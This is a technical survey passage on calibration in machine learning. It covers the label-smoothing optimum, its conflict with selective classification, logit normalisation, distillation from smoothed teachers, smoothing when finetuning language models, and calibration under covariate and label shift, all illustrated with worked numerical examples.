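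Singh and colleagues reply that disagreement persists even among experts, and that who the annotators are influences their answers. This is a good answer for judgments like politeness, where the model should predict people's opinions. Tao and colleagues extend the argument to skin lesions, about which dermatologists disagree. But a biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion is malignant, so a model calibrated to dermatologists' votes predicts what a dermatologist would say rather than what the patient has. For their lesion experiments, Tao and colleagues simulated annotators whose answers depended on each picture's consensus diagnosis and a table of typical confusions. The results show that the method can match a given spread of votes, but not that the spread is the right target.

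Careful collection can remove some errors. Pavlovic and colleagues excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks, and the "unsure" option let annotators mark doubt instead of guessing. In the examples they inspected, networks had less trouble with obvious slips than with digits that people could reasonably read in two ways. They call this observation preliminary. The correlation between model entropy and annotator entropy on unseen examples also shows that disagreement is not all random slips, because a model could not predict those. The correlation cannot rule out systematic error, since difficult pictures also cause predictable mistakes.

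For some MNIST digits, the correct label depends on what the label is meant to capture. In one case, the writer meant a 7, which is the original label, but most people read a 1, so their votes favor that instead. A bank that reads cheques needs to know what the writer meant, so votes would be the wrong target for it, however carefully it collected them.

In Leznik's main example, a radiologist is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignant tumour, and Leznik treats this 70% as the answer a model should reproduce. If only half of the scans that the radiologist rates at 70% turn out to be malignant, a model that copies the radiologist has a SMECE of zero on those scans but an ECE of 0.20 against the biopsies. SMECE cannot detect a miscalibrated source because it compares the model only with that source. When outcomes become known later, a developer can train on the soft targets and then fit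 the temperature to the outcomes.

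## Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a model on deliberately inaccurate targets. It takes a share α (written ε in the earlier formula) of each hard label's probability and spreads it equally over all K classes, including classes that nobody would confuse with the correct one. A model that fits these targets well is calibrated to a distorted version of the true label distribution.

### The optimum

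Suppose class k is the correct answer for an input with probability p_k. The hard labels for that input average to p, so the smoothed labels average to a slightly flatter distribution. Forward KL averages its targets, which makes this the best output:

q_k = (1 − α) · p_k + α/K

With K = 10 and α = 0.1, label smoothing changes a true probability of 0.9 to 0.82, 0.5 to 0.46, and 0 to 0.01. The distortion is α(p_k − 1/K), or 0.08 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.5, so a well-fitted model is most underconfident when the true probability is highest. Smoothed cross-entropy is therefore not a proper scoring rule for the true probabilities.

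The distortion keeps the classes in the same order, and anyone who knows α can reverse it with p_k = (q_k − α/K)/(1 − α). Temperature scaling can't reverse it exactly because the temperature needed depends on the probabilities. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, turning 0.82 back into 0.9 requires T = 0.85, while turning 0.46 back into 0.5 requires T = 0.93.

With label smoothing, the cross-entropy loss can't fall below the entropy of the smoothed label, even when an input has only one possible label. At α = 0.1, this minimum is 0.50 for 10 classes and 1.01 for 1,000 classes. A training loss above the validation loss may only mean that the developer smoothed the training labels but not the validation labels. By the entropy identity, the average entropy of a converged model's outputs on its training data can't fall below the entropy of the smoothed label either.

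### When two errors cancel

A large image network can memorise its training labels. Training with hard labels then pushes its confidence on the training set towards 1, while smoothed labels with α = 0.1 and ten classes hold it at 0.91. This limit also applies, at least roughly, to new images.

Suppose the network is right on 85% of new pictures, and its average confidence is 0.98 after training on hard labels and 0.90 after training on smoothed ones. Smoothing has then cut its overconfidence from 0.13 to 0.05. On an easier task where the network is right 97% of the time, the same two confidences would make it overconfident by 0.01 with hard labels and underconfident by 0.07 with smoothed ones.

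If confidence on new pictures equaled the limit, the α that matched it to an accuracy of a would be (1 − a) · K/(K − 1). For ten classes, this is 0.167 at 85% accuracy and 0.033 at 97%. Developers usually choose α before they know the accuracy, and the habitual choice of 0.1 happens to suit many overfitted networks. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that smoothing could improve calibration about as much as temperature scaling. But a smoothed label contains no information about which pictures are difficult, so the correction can be right on average and wrong for most individual pictures.

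### Smoothing and the confidence penalty

Write u for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts:

(1 − α) · (−log q_y) + α · KL(u || q) + α log K

Label smoothing is thus ordinary cross-entropy, with a slightly lower weight, plus a forward KL whose target is the uniform distribution. The confidence penalty, also called entropy regularisation, instead subtracts a multiple β of the output's entropy from the loss. Since H(q) = log K − KL(q || u), that loss is

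−log q_y + β · KL(q || u) − β log K

*The Devil Is in the Margin* (Liu, 2022) describes label smoothing as implicitly maximising entropy. Both penalties pull the output distribution p towards the uniform distribution u, but label smoothing penalises KL(u‖p), while maximising entropy penalises the reverse KL, KL(p‖u).

KL(u || q) becomes infinite when any class probability goes to 0, whereas KL(q || u) never exceeds log K. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) treats the two penalties as members of one family and points out that label smoothing rules out zero probabilities, while the confidence penalty allows them. Meister and colleagues consider the exclusion of zeros a defect for text generation, where most words are impossible at any given point. A language model that fitted its smoothed targets exactly at α = 0.1 would draw about one word in ten uniformly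 from its whole vocabulary. The chance of generating a hundred words without such a draw would be about 0.00003, so in practice the model needs a lower sampling temperature or a cut-off for unlikely words. Meister and colleagues also found that the entropy of the trained model explained most of the variation in performance, whichever penalty had produced it.

Softmax can't output an exact zero, so for ordinary classifiers the penalties differ in how they treat very small and very large probabilities. The table shows how strongly each KL term pushes on the top logit when there are ten classes and the other nine are equally likely.

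| Confidence | Pressure from KL(u \|\| q) | Pressure from KL(q \|\| u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.009 |

Label smoothing has its strongest effect on the most confident outputs. The confidence penalty acts mainly on moderately confident outputs and has almost no effect on a model that is already close to certain. Reverse KL also has almost no effect on a student that is confidently wrong.

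Equal weights don't make the penalties equally strong, either. For a hard label that the network has memorised, the best confidence is:

| Penalty | 10 classes | 50,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.81 |

Under the confidence penalty, each wrong class gets probability exp(−1/β − H(q)). These probabilities sum to nearly zero with ten classes but to 0.19 with 50,000, so a weight tuned on a small image dataset is a poor guide to the right weight for a language model.

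### Selective classification

Many applications need a classifier that can decline to answer, so that a doctor or a driver takes over when the model is unsure. In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is its error rate on those. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk, provided the errors have lower confidence than the correct answers. Only the order of the confidences matters, so raising every true top probability to the 1000th power would ruin calibration but leave selective classification optimal.

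Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested whether smoothing preserves this order. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a convolutional ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, and a third network to classify every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes. They trained every model from scratch, varied only α between runs, and left out mixup and similar augmentations, which change the labels. They evaluated the ImageNet models on 40,000 images.

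The table gives the area under each risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better). The fourth column gives the share of images the ResNet-50 could answer with an error rate of 1%. All figures except α are percentages.

| α | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 AURC | ResNet-50 coverage at 1% error | Transformer error | Transformer AURC | Cityscapes AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 6.55 | 15.66 | 25.9 | 7.51 | 0.49 |
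| 0.1 | 22.6 | 7.25 | 0.05 | 25.3 | 7.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.62 | 0.06 | 25.0 | 7.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 22.7 | 7.89 | 0.02 | 25.1 | 8.26 | 0.90 |

Smoothing made both ImageNet classifiers slightly more accurate, but their confidence scores became worse at separating correct predictions from errors. At an error rate of 1%, the ResNet-50 trained on hard labels could classify about 6,260 of the 40,000 images, while the one trained with α = 0.1 could classify about 20. The disadvantage was much smaller at high coverage, where the smoothed models were slightly ahead, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement. In one street scene, both versions of the Cityscapes network labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the smoothed version did so with high confidence.

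This result is odd at first sight, because the optimum (1 − α)p + α/K puts the inputs in the same order as p does. The explanation must lie in inputs that the model doesn't fit well. Xia and colleagues looked for it in the gradients. At the same output q, the smoothed loss and ordinary cross-entropy differ in their gradient on logit k by

α · (p_k − 1/K)

For the predicted class, p_k is the probability that the prediction is correct. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be correct.

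The effect is easier to see in the gap between two logits, since softmax depends only on these gaps. The 1/K cancels, and smoothing narrows the gap between the predicted class and its main rival with a force equal to α times the difference between their true probabilities. For example, a network trained with α = 0.1 might be equally confident about two pictures. In the first, the predicted class has a true probability of 0.95 and the rival 0.05, so smoothing narrows the gap with a force of 0.09. In the second, the network predicts the wrong class, which has a true probability of 0.4 against the rival's 0.6. The force is then −0.02, so smoothing slightly widens the gap and makes the network more confident in its mistake.

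Ordinary cross-entropy still corrects the second picture, and with enough capacity and data that correction would prevail. The analysis compares two gradients at a single output and doesn't follow a whole training run, and Xia and colleagues offer it as a potential explanation. It also uses the true probabilities, while training uses one label per picture, though they report similar conclusions with the actual labels. The measured damage remains even if the explanation is incomplete.

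### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it can improve while the ranking of errors gets worse. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly:

| Model | Confidence on the 80 correct answers | Confidence on the 20 errors | ECE, ten equal bins | Error rate on the 80 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.182 | 0% |
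| Smoothed labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.014 | 25% |

The first model is badly overconfident, but a confidence threshold of 0.97 removes all its errors. The second is almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, because all its answers fall into one bin whose average confidence is close to 0.80. But its most confident answers are its mistakes, so a threshold just above 0.81 would leave only errors.

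This is an extreme case, but it shows why calibration error alone is a poor reason to choose smoothing. One temperature fitted on held-out data would repair most of the first model's calibration, but no temperature could help the second, because the problem is how it ranks its predictions by confidence. A developer who needs the model to abstain should therefore look at the risk-coverage curve.

### Logit normalisation

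Some damaged models can be repaired without retraining. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) studied 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, some of which were accurate but very poor at detecting their own errors. The worst was EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage and rose as the confidence threshold became stricter.

Their method replaces the softmax confidence with a score computed from the logits. It subtracts the average logit z̄, divides by the size of the resulting vector, and takes the largest entry:

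score = max_k (z_k − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖_p

Here ‖v‖_p is (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p), and p = 2 gives the ordinary length. The developer chooses p by minimising the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on a small labelled set. The predicted class stays the same. With this score, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a 2% error rate on the 55.3% of images it answered. Across the 84 models, selective performance after the repair depended almost entirely on accuracy. One labelled example per class was enough to improve a normalised version of the AURC by up to 62%.

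The new score can reverse the order of two outputs. With four classes, the logits (6, 0, 0, 0) give a softmax confidence of 0.993, and (10, 4, 0, 0) give 0.997. The second output has the larger top logit, but its second-largest logit also stands out from the rest. After normalisation with p = 2, the scores are 0.87 and 0.79, so the second output is now ranked as less certain.

Xia and colleagues use their gradient argument to explain why normalisation restores selective performance. Smoothing leaves the top logit relatively high on likely errors, and at a given softmax confidence, normalisation assigns lower confidence to predictions with a higher top logit. Normalisation raised the coverage of their ResNet-50 with α = 0.2 from 0.06% to 22.31% at 1% error, well above the 15.66% that the model trained on hard labels reached using softmax confidence without normalisation. They also found that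 many models with surprisingly poor selective performance in earlier benchmarks had been trained with label smoothing. Smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it.

The normalised score isn't a probability, so a system that has to report a probability as well as abstain needs a separate calibration step. Normalisation and calibration both need access to the logits.

### Smoothed teachers

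Label smoothing causes another problem when the smoothed model is used as a teacher. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher given an image of a BMW assigns a higher probability to "garbage truck" than to "carrot". A smoothed hard label with α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes assigns 0.0001 to each. If a teacher matched these labels exactly on its training images, a student trained on the same images would receive plain label smoothing, and the teacher would add nothing. Raising the distillation temperature wouldn't help, because the two probabilities would be equal at every temperature.

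Müller and colleagues found in 2019 that teachers trained with label smoothing were often more accurate than teachers trained on hard labels, but produced worse students. Label smoothing made pictures of the same class form tight clusters in the layer before the logits, which removed most of the information about how much a given picture resembled other classes.

Later work disagreed about how general this is. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation?*, tested image classification and translation and concluded that smoothed teachers can produce good students in many settings. Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, tried to reconcile the two findings by looking at the distillation temperature. At high temperatures, the student's representations of a class move towards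 those of similar classes, which cancels the benefit of the better teacher. They recommend a low temperature for students of smoothed teachers. This fits the arithmetic above, since a high temperature gives more weight to the small probabilities, which smoothing has made uninformative.

#### Self-distillation as smoothing for each example

The comparison also works in the other direction. In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same architecture, so the teacher has no extra capacity to pass on, yet the student often does better. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, explain this by treating the teacher's output as a prior, a belief about the class probabilities before the label arrives. A prior that is the same for every input and favours no class gives the loss

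−log q_y − (β/K) · Σ_k log q_k

Dividing this loss by 1 + β gives cross-entropy on a smoothed label with α = β/(1 + β), so β = 1/9 corresponds to α = 0.1. A teacher supplies a different prior for each input, so it can smooth the label of an ambiguous picture heavily and that of a typical one very little.

They tested the idea by distilling a 34-layer network into itself for ten generations on CIFAR-100, without hard labels and at T = 1. Test accuracy generally rose over the generations, and so did the average entropy of the teachers' predictions on the training set. The predictions also generally increased in what they call confidence diversity, which is how widely the probability of the correct class varies from picture to picture. Ordinary label smoothing raises average entropy but does nothing to encourage confidence diversity.

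Zhang and Sabuncu then kept a single teacher and softened only its outputs, with a range of temperatures. One generation with a good temperature beat the best of the ten generations at T = 1. The teacher's entropy kept rising with T, but its confidence diversity levelled off after T = 2.5, at about the T where the student's accuracy stopped improving. Too high a temperature also worsened the student's log-loss. This suggests that variation between examples matters, but temperature changes both properties at once, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. They also designed a form of smoothing whose strength varies between examples without a separately trained teacher, and it often outperformed ordinary smoothing.

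### Smoothing when finetuning language models

Finetuning a pretrained language model on example answers usually makes it overconfident, and two papers from 2025 tried label smoothing as a remedy. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) finetuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on instructions and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Smoothing lowered the calibration error and had a negligible effect on accuracy.

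The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and much smaller for the versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ratio between the vocabulary size and the length of the vector from which the model computes its logits. A short vector limits how concentrated the output can become over a very large vocabulary, which limits overconfidence and leaves little for smoothing to correct. When they used temperature scaling or logit capping to push models towards overconfidence, the benefit of smoothing returned. This agrees with the view that smoothing introduces an error that helps only when it offsets an opposite error.

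Label smoothing requires the logits of every word in the vocabulary, and many memory-saving implementations of cross-entropy don't support it. Huang and colleagues wrote one that does, and it adds little memory use or running time.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, investigated which examples cause the overconfidence. They sorted the training questions by whether the pretrained model could already answer them, then finetuned Llama 3 8B on sets of equal size with different mixtures of the two kinds. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions increased. On familiar questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas on unfamiliar ones the two rose together.

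They therefore treat examples whose loss is below a threshold as already known, add a penalty only to those, and train on the rest with plain cross-entropy. They update the threshold during training, using a random sample of the training questions. The penalty can be label smoothing or the confidence penalty, so the results directly compare the two KL directions. The figures are expected calibration errors in percent on five question-answering tasks.

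| Task | Ordinary finetuning | Temperature scaling | Smoothing on known examples | Confidence penalty on known examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.20 | 9.90 | 2.50 | 7.30 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.50 | 12.30 | 4.80 | 7.40 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.50 | 15.40 | 8.90 | 7.00 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.80 | 11.50 | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ | 9.54 | 7.70 | 1.97 | 7.68 |

Smoothing was better on three tasks and the confidence penalty on two, so neither KL direction is the safer default here. Smoothing matched the accuracy of ordinary finetuning or raised it by up to 2.1 percentage points. Smoothing every example instead of only the known ones lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smoothing interfering with learning on the unfamiliar examples.

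The temperature-scaling column is a surprisingly weak baseline. A single temperature removed only about a fifth of the calibration error here, compared with more than 90% in the image network of Guo and colleagues. Small validation sets may explain part of the shortfall on some tasks, such as the smaller WinoGrande set with only 80 questions, but not on BoolQ, which had 1,000. The gap between smoothing and a well-fitted temperature may therefore be narrower than it appears in the table.

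## Confidence when the test data differ from the training data

Every loss described so far compares outputs with targets only on the training inputs. On other inputs, a classifier's confidence depends on how the network extrapolates, and two models that fit the same targets perfectly can give different outputs.

Soft targets keep a classifier's logits moderate at the training inputs, but they don't stop the logits from growing elsewhere. For example, a yes/no classifier with one feature x might be trained on two inputs, with a target for "yes" of 0.2 at x = −1 and 0.8 at x = 1. Matching these targets requires logits of −1.39 and 1.39. A classifier with the logit 1.39x fits both targets, and so does one that uses 1.39x between −1 and 1 and keeps the logit constant outside that range. Forward and reverse KL are zero for both models on the training data, but at x = 5 the first model gives "yes"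 a probability of 0.999 and the second gives it 0.8.

### Changed inputs and changed class frequencies

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for each input stay the same. For example, a photo service might start to receive more blurry pictures. A model that gives the true probabilities for every input stays calibrated, because 80% of the inputs it classifies with probability 0.8 belong to the predicted class, whatever the mix.

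A model that is calibrated only on average can lose its calibration when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the true probability of "dog" is 0.9 for sharp pictures and 0.5 for blurry ones, and the model cannot tell the two apart. If half of the training pictures are blurry, training with forward KL leads the model to predict 0.7 for every picture, and "dog" is right 70% of the time. If 80% of the new pictures are blurry, "dog" is right only 58% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 0.12. If 80% are sharp, it is underconfident by the same amount.

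In a label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This miscalibrates even a model that learned the training distribution perfectly, because the probability of a class depends on how common the class is as well as on the input. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two classes change by the same factor as the ratio of their frequencies. Suppose half of the patients in the training population are ill, and the correct probability of disease for a particular scan is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of patients in the test population are ill, the ratio of ill to healthy patients falls from 1 to 1/9, so the odds fall to 4/9 and the correct probability falls to 0.31.

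A developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct the model by adding log(new frequency / old frequency) to each logit. In the example, this adds −1.61 to the logit for "ill" and 0.59 to the one for "healthy". Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because the prediction has to change to "healthy", and temperature scaling leaves the order of the logits unchanged.

A student also learns the class frequencies in its teacher's training data. If the teacher trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, its soft target for the scan is 0.8, even if the student trains on data from a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. Forward KL at T = 1 teaches the student to reproduce 0.8. The student would learn 0.31 from the clinic's hard labels, or from soft targets if the developer had corrected the teacher's logits for the clinic's class frequencies before distillation.

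### How softer outputs can look like robustness

A model with lower confidence on every input often has a lower calibration error on shifted data, even if it cannot recognise the shift. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 0.90 on familiar data and 0.80 on shifted data, and each model's average confidence is the same on both.

| Average confidence | Gap on familiar data | Gap on shifted data |
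|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.07, overconfident | 0.17, overconfident |
| 0.82 | 0.08, underconfident | 0.02, overconfident |

In both models, accuracy fell by 0.10 and confidence stayed the same, so confidence minus accuracy rose by 0.10. The second, softer model looks far more robust only because its confidence started 0.08 below its accuracy and so ended just 0.02 above it. If its accuracy fell to 0.60 and its confidence stayed at 0.82, it would be overconfident by 0.22.

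A model that detected the shift would lower its confidence by about as much as its accuracy fell. To test for this, a developer can calibrate both models on familiar data and then compare them on shifted data. In the example, calibration would bring both models' confidence to 0.90, leaving both overconfident by 0.10 on the shifted data. A training loss that only lowers confidence by a fixed amount loses its advantage in this test.

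### Training losses compared under real shifts

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of how uncertainty methods perform when the test data differ from the training data. They found that the usual calibration after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), Karandikar, Cain and colleagues reported that losses aimed at calibration gave better uncertainty estimates under dataset shift than cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling. The ordinary ECE gives no useful gradient, because a prediction belongs entirely to one bin until it jumps to the next. They made the error differentiable by letting each prediction belong partly to several bins. Choosing the temperature to minimise this differentiable ECE also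 reduced calibration error on artificially corrupted images more than choosing it by cross-entropy did.

The most extensive test of common losses under realistic shifts is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with images that included everyday photographs, wildlife pictures, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal images and tissue slides. The shifts came from new scanners, staining methods, places and populations. In four of the tasks, the class frequencies changed as well.

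Each model used one of five losses: plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (the confidence penalty), both together, or focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already classifies confidently. The smoothing share was 0.05 and the penalty weight 0.1 on every task. Roschewitz and colleagues chose these values for the best average calibration on data resembling the training data, since a developer would not have the shifted data in advance.

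Among models trained from scratch, combining smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks with everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty was as consistent when used alone. Accuracy was similar for all the losses.

A calculation helps explain why the two penalties work better together. For a memorised label in the 17-class task, the confidence that minimises the loss is 0.999 with the entropy penalty alone, 0.953 with smoothing alone, and 0.912 with both. The entropy penalty has almost no effect on a nearly certain output, but smoothing makes the output less certain, which allows the entropy penalty to reduce confidence further.

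Lowering confidence often worsened calibration on familiar data. After post-hoc calibration, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Both results would be expected if the combined penalty mainly lowered confidence everywhere, but the study does not prove this because it reports ECE and Brier scores rather than signed gaps between confidence and accuracy. The result also differs from that of Karandikar and colleagues, who studied other losses and partly relied on artificial corruptions.

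#### Calibrating with unrelated images

Of the steps taken after training, the choice of calibration data helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures to the validation set, about one for every ten familiar images, and labeled each with the uniform distribution. They then fitted the usual calibrators to the combined set. These calibrators worked better under shift on every task, although the textures were unrelated to chest X-rays or mammograms.

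Suppose a two-class model assigns a probability of 0.95 to every prediction and is right on 95% of 1,000 validation images, so the best temperature for temperature scaling is 1. The developer then adds 100 texture images with targets of (0.5, 0.5) to the validation set, and the model assigns 0.95 to its predictions on these too. The average target for the predicted class falls to (950 + 50)/1,100 = 0.909, and the best temperature rises to 1.28. The model is now underconfident by 0.04 on data like the original validation images. If its accuracy drops to 0.85 on shifted data, it is overconfident there by 0.06, compared with 0.10 at a temperature of 1.

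This single temperature still applies to every input, so the model cannot recognise shifted images any better than before. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a more elaborate method that sets a separate temperature for each input from its energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k). This could in principle adjust for unfamiliar inputs, but temperature scaling with texture images did at least as well. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far the input's representation inside the network is from those of familiar examples. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides, and changed little on many other tasks.

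#### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, so its confidence varies with how much they agree on an input. If three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94, the average is 0.94. If they give 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, it is 0.55. Separately trained networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data but can disagree on other inputs.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than their members, whatever the calibration method. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better on shifted data, while calibrating the average usually worked better on data like the training data. Using texture images, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse. One possible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, so further softening makes the ensemble underconfident.

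Networks that started from large pretrained models were also much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Among the pretrained networks, smoothing plus entropy regularisation gave the best uncorrected calibration on six of the eight tasks, and the texture images again helped.

### What students inherit on unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble takes several times as much computation to run as one network, which makes it an obvious choice of teacher for distillation. But Huang writes the distillation objective as a sum of KL divergences over a fixed set of training inputs. An ensemble is less confident on unfamiliar inputs because its members disagree there, and if they mostly agree on the training data, the student's soft targets reflect little of that disagreement.

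In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) distilled ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 into students, using forward KL at T = 1 and no hard labels. On new CIFAR-10 images, the students' log-loss and Brier scores were about as good as the ensembles'. But on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the students were more confident than the ensembles.

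*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Lee and Cheon measured how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation. Students had nearly the same AUROC as teachers of the same architecture, although the students trained only on familiar pictures.

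The two results are compatible, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose an ensemble has a confidence of 0.90 on familiar pictures and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, while its student has 0.99 and 0.80. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but the student is much too confident on pictures it cannot classify. The teachers also differed. Lee and Cheon used single networks, so their students did not have to reproduce disagreement between several models.

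Their strongest evidence comes from teachers that had also trained on unfamiliar pictures, by a method explained below. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for one such teacher, whose unfamiliar pictures came from TinyImageNet, and for two students that saw no unfamiliar pictures during training.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Teacher | Student, same architecture | Student, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
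| Handwritten digits | 84.28 | 90.95 | 93.30 |
| Clothing | 95.16 | 96.03 | 96.61 |
| House numbers | 94.19 | 94.50 | 94.19 |
| LSUN scenes | 99.99 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.99 | 99.78 | 99.83 |

The DenseNet student had a different design and half as many weights, so shared architecture cannot explain the match. The teacher's soft targets on familiar pictures evidently contained enough information to change how the students responded to other pictures. The paper does not identify which feature of the targets has this effect.

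Label smoothing had the opposite effect. In the same experiments it lowered the AUROC at every strength, even where it improved the ECE, and stronger smoothing lowered the AUROC further. Smoothing causes the same conflict between calibration and ranking in selective classification.

#### Recent results

In a newer study of language classifiers, *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim and colleagues trained teachers and students to sort bank customers' questions into 77 types, then tested them on questions from other datasets. Their method corrects the teacher's overconfidence before distillation. The table compares it with the best of three other distillation methods by AUROC and by the share of unfamiliar questions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. All figures are percentages.

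| Unfamiliar questions | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, corrected teacher | Let through, best other method | Let through, corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.91 | 94.52 | 30.08 | 24.24 |
| MASSIVE | 95.80 | 96.79 | 29.59 | 20.12 |

The AUROC gains are small, but the classifier accepts about a fifth to a third fewer unfamiliar questions at the threshold. The comparison does not include ordinary distillation on the teacher's probabilities, so it does not isolate the effect of correcting the teacher.

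The paper also reports an ECE computed only on wrong predictions, which equals the average confidence on errors because accuracy is zero in every bin. On the bank questions it was 0.277, compared with 0.747 or more for the other methods, but a model could achieve the same by being less confident about everything. Kim and colleagues claim better calibration under shift, but they list real-world shift among the conditions still to test.

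*Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) also leaves distribution shift untested for its main findings, as the paper acknowledges. It distils large models for tabular data into small ones and tests them on 153 datasets, always with training and test data from the same source. Students made of decision trees had an ECE within about 0.01 of their teacher's, while small neural networks were 0.02 to 0.04 worse. Temperature scaling on 5% of the data removed most of that difference.

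When the student is an AI agent that acts in many steps, its own choices can make the test data differ from the training data. If it has a 98% chance of making the same choice as its teacher at each step, the chance that it is still on the teacher's path after 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. By then it is usually in a situation that the teacher would not have reached.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an estimate of reliability fitted to the teacher's histories is too optimistic for the student, which meets different situations and fails in some that the teacher would handle. Training the student on its own text, as in on-policy distillation, exposes it to the situations it reaches. No study covered by the survey tests whether this also makes the estimate reliable.

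### Letting the teacher label unfamiliar inputs

Soft targets have a practical advantage under distribution shift, because a teacher can label any input without a human annotator. For example, a developer can run the teacher on unlabelled pictures from a new camera and add the results to the student's training set. Forward KL then trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on those pictures too.

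A cropped or mirrored copy of a training picture ordinarily keeps the target that the teacher gave the original. Englesson and Azizpour instead ran the ensemble on each altered copy and used that output as the target, which noticeably improved the students' entropy on house-number photographs. Stronger alterations than those used in ordinary training also helped, presumably because they expose the student to more of the ensemble's disagreement.

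The student can only learn to copy the teacher's predictions on the new inputs, and those predictions may be wrong. If the teacher is less accurate on pictures from a new camera but just as confident, the student learns the same overconfidence. Unlabelled pictures contain no evidence about the teacher's mistakes. A few human labels for the new pictures would reveal the problem, and an ensemble whose members disagree on those pictures would reduce it.

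*Beyond Dark Knowledge* studies teachers that were trained on ordinary pictures but labelled blends of two pictures (mixup) during distillation. Given a half-and-half blend, a perfectly linear teacher would output the average of its outputs for the two pictures. The paper finds that the KL divergence from that average to the teacher's actual output often exceeds the output's entropy, and interprets this as confusion in the teacher.

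A confident teacher produces the same result. If a teacher outputs (0.99, 0.01) instead of (0.5, 0.5) for an equal blend of a dog and a cat, the divergence is 1.61 and the entropy of its output is only 0.056, so the ratio is about 29. A high ratio can therefore mean that the teacher gives a confident prediction for an input that has no single correct class, and forward KL would train the student to match that confidence.

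The students fitted their teachers much less closely on blends than on real pictures:

| Teacher | KL from teacher to student, real pictures | KL from teacher to student, blends |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.039 | 0.320 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.040 | 0.821 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.071 | 0.469 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.055 | 0.216 |

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* treats the larger gap as a sign that the student learned something it did not get from its teacher, since every student was also more linear than its teacher on blends of two pictures. A simpler explanation is that a small student cannot reproduce its teacher's abrupt changes between the two pictures and smooths them out. Either way, the student differs from its teacher where the teacher is least reliable, which may be an advantage.

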